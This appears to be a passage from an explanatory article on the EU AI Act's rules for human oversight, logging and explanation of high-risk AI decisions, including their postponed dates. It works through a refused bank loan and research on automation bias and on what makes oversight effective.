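| Article 14 | Monitor, notice anomalies, override, stop | Live information, plus working controls | Overseer |
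| Article 14 | Interpret the output | A mental model and live information, with reasons if the system gives them | Overseer |
| Article 12 | Keep logs | A record to monitor now and review later | Mainly provider and deployer |
| Article 86 | Explain the decision | Reasons afterward | Person affected |

Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system while it is in use. "Live" information can be slower for a loan program than for a car, because it only has to arrive before the bank sends the refusal.

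### What applies now

Articles 12, 13 and 14 do not apply yet. The 2026 amendment postponed them because technical standards were late and many national authorities were not ready. For credit scoring, benefits and the other uses listed in the Act's Annex III, they will apply from December 2, 2027 instead of August 2, 2026. For AI in regulated products, the date moved from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

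The amendment did not postpone the chapter containing Article 86, so the article has formally applied since August 2, 2026. It probably gives a loan applicant little so far, because the rules that define which systems are high-risk were postponed. The amended Article 111 also exempts operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the new dates, unless the design later changes significantly. Read literally, that exemption covers Article 86 too, so a bank that installs a scoring program in 2026 and never significantly changes its design might never have to comply. Systems meant for public authorities have a final deadline of August 2, 2030, so someone refused a benefit could gain a right under Article 86 even if someone refused a loan does not.

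In the meantime, applicants can turn to the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. AlgoSoc, a research program on algorithms in society, reports that an adviser to the EU's top court read this as covering both the method of calculation and the reasons for a particular result. The court itself recognized a right to an explanation in a 2025 judgment about a credit check. Article 86 is broader in that it also covers decisions a person makes based on the system's output, but it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

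One rule about overseers' understanding is in force, but the amendment weakened it. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They must now "take measures to support" that knowledge, but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

Europe also has no finished standard on human oversight. This matters because the Act presumes that a system complies if it conforms to an officially published standard. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest.

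The Commission must issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, which include the three articles on logs, transparency and oversight. In August 2026, Kowalski (2026), a lawyer, advised companies to study the Commission's draft guidance on the preliminary question of which systems are high-risk. For Article 14 itself, companies can consult the *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency. The EU's data protection supervisor has also published a TechDispatch (2025) on human oversight of automated decisions. Following either document does not create a presumption that a company complies.

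### One refused loan

Suppose a bank's program scores loan applications from 0 to 100 and recommends refusing anyone below 60. An applicant scores 54, mainly because her credit record still shows a €4,000 debt that she repaid last year. The loan officer sees the recommendation and refuses the loan.

| | What the officer needs | What the applicant needs |
|---|---|---|
| Before | To know that the program often works from outdated records | To know that the bank uses a program |
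| During the decision | The score, the cutoff and a warning that this record is 14 months old | Usually nothing |
| Afterward | Figures showing whether refusals have become unusually common | The program's role, the debt as the main reason, and the source of the record |

The officer needs the first two items together, because a warning about an old record means little to someone who does not know that old records often cause wrong scores.

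The officer also has to watch for problems that no single application reveals. For programs that match people to jobs, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues (2025) distinguish reviewing individual matches from monitoring the program's overall performance, where long-term discrimination would show up. Their discussion appears in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science center. Suppose the bank's refusal rate for one group of applicants rises from 20% to 35%. An officer who handles ten of their applications a month would see refusals rise from two to three or four, which could easily be chance. Across 1,000 applications, the bank would see refusals rise from 200 to 350, an increase that chance could not easily explain.

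Stopping the system is more complicated than in a car or an aircraft. The Dagstuhl participants asked what a "safe state" means for systems that do not work in real time. Applicants have to wait if the bank switches off its program, but some people may go without income if a benefits office does the same, unless staff can take over the decisions.

### Explanations for contesting a decision

An explanation that does not help a loan officer check an AI's decision can still help the applicant challenge it. If the reason given for refusing a loan is "unpaid debt of €4,000", the officer has no cause for doubt, because that is a sensible reason to refuse. An applicant who has paid the debt knows that the reason is false and can send the bank a receipt. Fok and Weld argued that explanations help people who work with an AI only if they make its answer easier to verify. This explanation does that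 for the applicant but not for the officer, who does not know that the debt was paid.

In experiments on over-reliance, explanations usually do little to help people catch errors, but that is not a reason to withhold explanations from applicants. Suppose 10 of a bank's 100 refusals result from wrong records, and its officers catch two of these whether or not they see an explanation. An experiment on the officers would find that explanations had no effect. But if the other eight applicants learn why they were refused and half of them prove the record wrong, the bank corrects four more refusals.

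A person may also have grounds to contest a decision based on an accurate prediction. A program could predict repayment well and still use information that the law forbids, such as a person's ethnic origin. BEUC, the European consumer organization that had called for Article 86, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that an explanation must enable people to recognize a violation of their rights. BEUC wants it to include the system's purpose, the types of personal data and the specific data used. Article 86 does not expressly require this much detail. A bank might try to satisfy "the main elements of the decision" by citing low creditworthiness, which would leave the applicant with nothing to check.

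The explanation also has to be true, which matters more to the applicant than whether it is quick to read. If her postcode had lowered the score but the bank named the debt, she could clear the debt and be refused again. The bank may not know the real reason, because it depends on the provider for information about the program, and Article 13 requires explanatory information only where applicable.

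Applicants cannot be relied on to report every error. Some will not have the time or confidence to complain, and some may never learn that a program was involved, because the Act's duty to tell them is among those postponed. Article 86 gives applicants a right to an explanation but not to a new decision. To seek a new decision, they need another route, such as the GDPR's right to contest fully automated decisions or the bank's own complaints procedure.

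### Does a duty to oversee produce effective oversight?

The Dagstuhl participants consider human oversight effective only if it reduces risks sufficiently, and they name four conditions for this. If the conditions aren't met, a law can put someone in the oversight role and still achieve little. The loan officer's job shows the conditions most clearly.

The officer needs epistemic access, meaning suitable knowledge of the relevant facts, which Articles 13 and 14 cover at length. The officer also needs causal power, the ability to change what happens. Article 14 requires a way to override the program, and Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. But officers have less power than the override button appears to give them if they need a manager's signature for every override or have too little time. An officer with 40 applications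 in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each. If tracing an old debt takes half an hour, the officer will mostly leave the button unused.

*Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025), a review of twelve articles, similarly distinguishes transparency, which lets an operator understand a system, from oversight, which also requires the authority and ability to intervene. It cites research in which people in automated vehicles often needed about 27 seconds to recover from another task before they could take over.

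The third condition is self-control, which presumably includes being able to keep checking when tired or when the program is nearly always right. The Act addresses this mainly by requiring that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since reminders to check carefully did not make people more accurate with the Recommender. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the Act, by placing this duty on providers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. They also expect the duty to be hard to enforce. Although a regulator can check whether the manual mentions automation bias, it can hardly check whether a busy officer had it in mind when making a decision.

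The fourth condition is fitting intentions, which means the officer has to want to do what the role is for. A bank undermines this if it pays staff by the number of files they close, however good its software is.

When an AI system identifies someone from biometric data such as their face, the Act also generally requires two people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can lift this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each person would confirm 40% of wrong matches, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would confirm only 16% (0.4 × 0.4). If the same blurred photo misled them both, the figure could be close to 40%.

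Anne Lauber-Rönsberg, a legal scholar at the seminar, pointed out that the duty does not apply to a system meant only for a "preparatory task," and asked how to interpret that exception. A program that sorts applications into piles can strongly influence what the officer decides, even though sorting may seem preparatory.

The duty is still useful because it obliges providers to build in controls they might otherwise leave out, and gives an officer who wants more time a legal argument to put to the bank. The Act also does not rely on the overseer alone. Article 14 is aimed particularly at risks that remain after the other requirements are met, and the Dagstuhl participants likewise describe oversight as the last layer of protection.

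Finding out whether a particular bank's oversight works is harder. The Act requires that people can "effectively" oversee a system but sets no minimum level of effectiveness, and Langer and colleagues report that legal criteria alone cannot settle what level is enough. If officers catch 30% of wrong refusals, for example, someone still has to judge whether that is acceptable.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that current logs usually record inputs, outputs, times and errors, but not how people divided the work and exercised oversight. A log could show that an officer accepted 200 recommendations in a row without showing whether the officer read them or whether any were wrong. The Dagstuhl participants propose measuring how well a system performs with and without its overseers, and how often the overseers detect and override wrong outputs. A bank could do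 this by adding old applications with known errors to its officers' work, much as Anthropic planted a dangerous command among its testers' requests. Articles 12 to 14 do not expressly require such a test.
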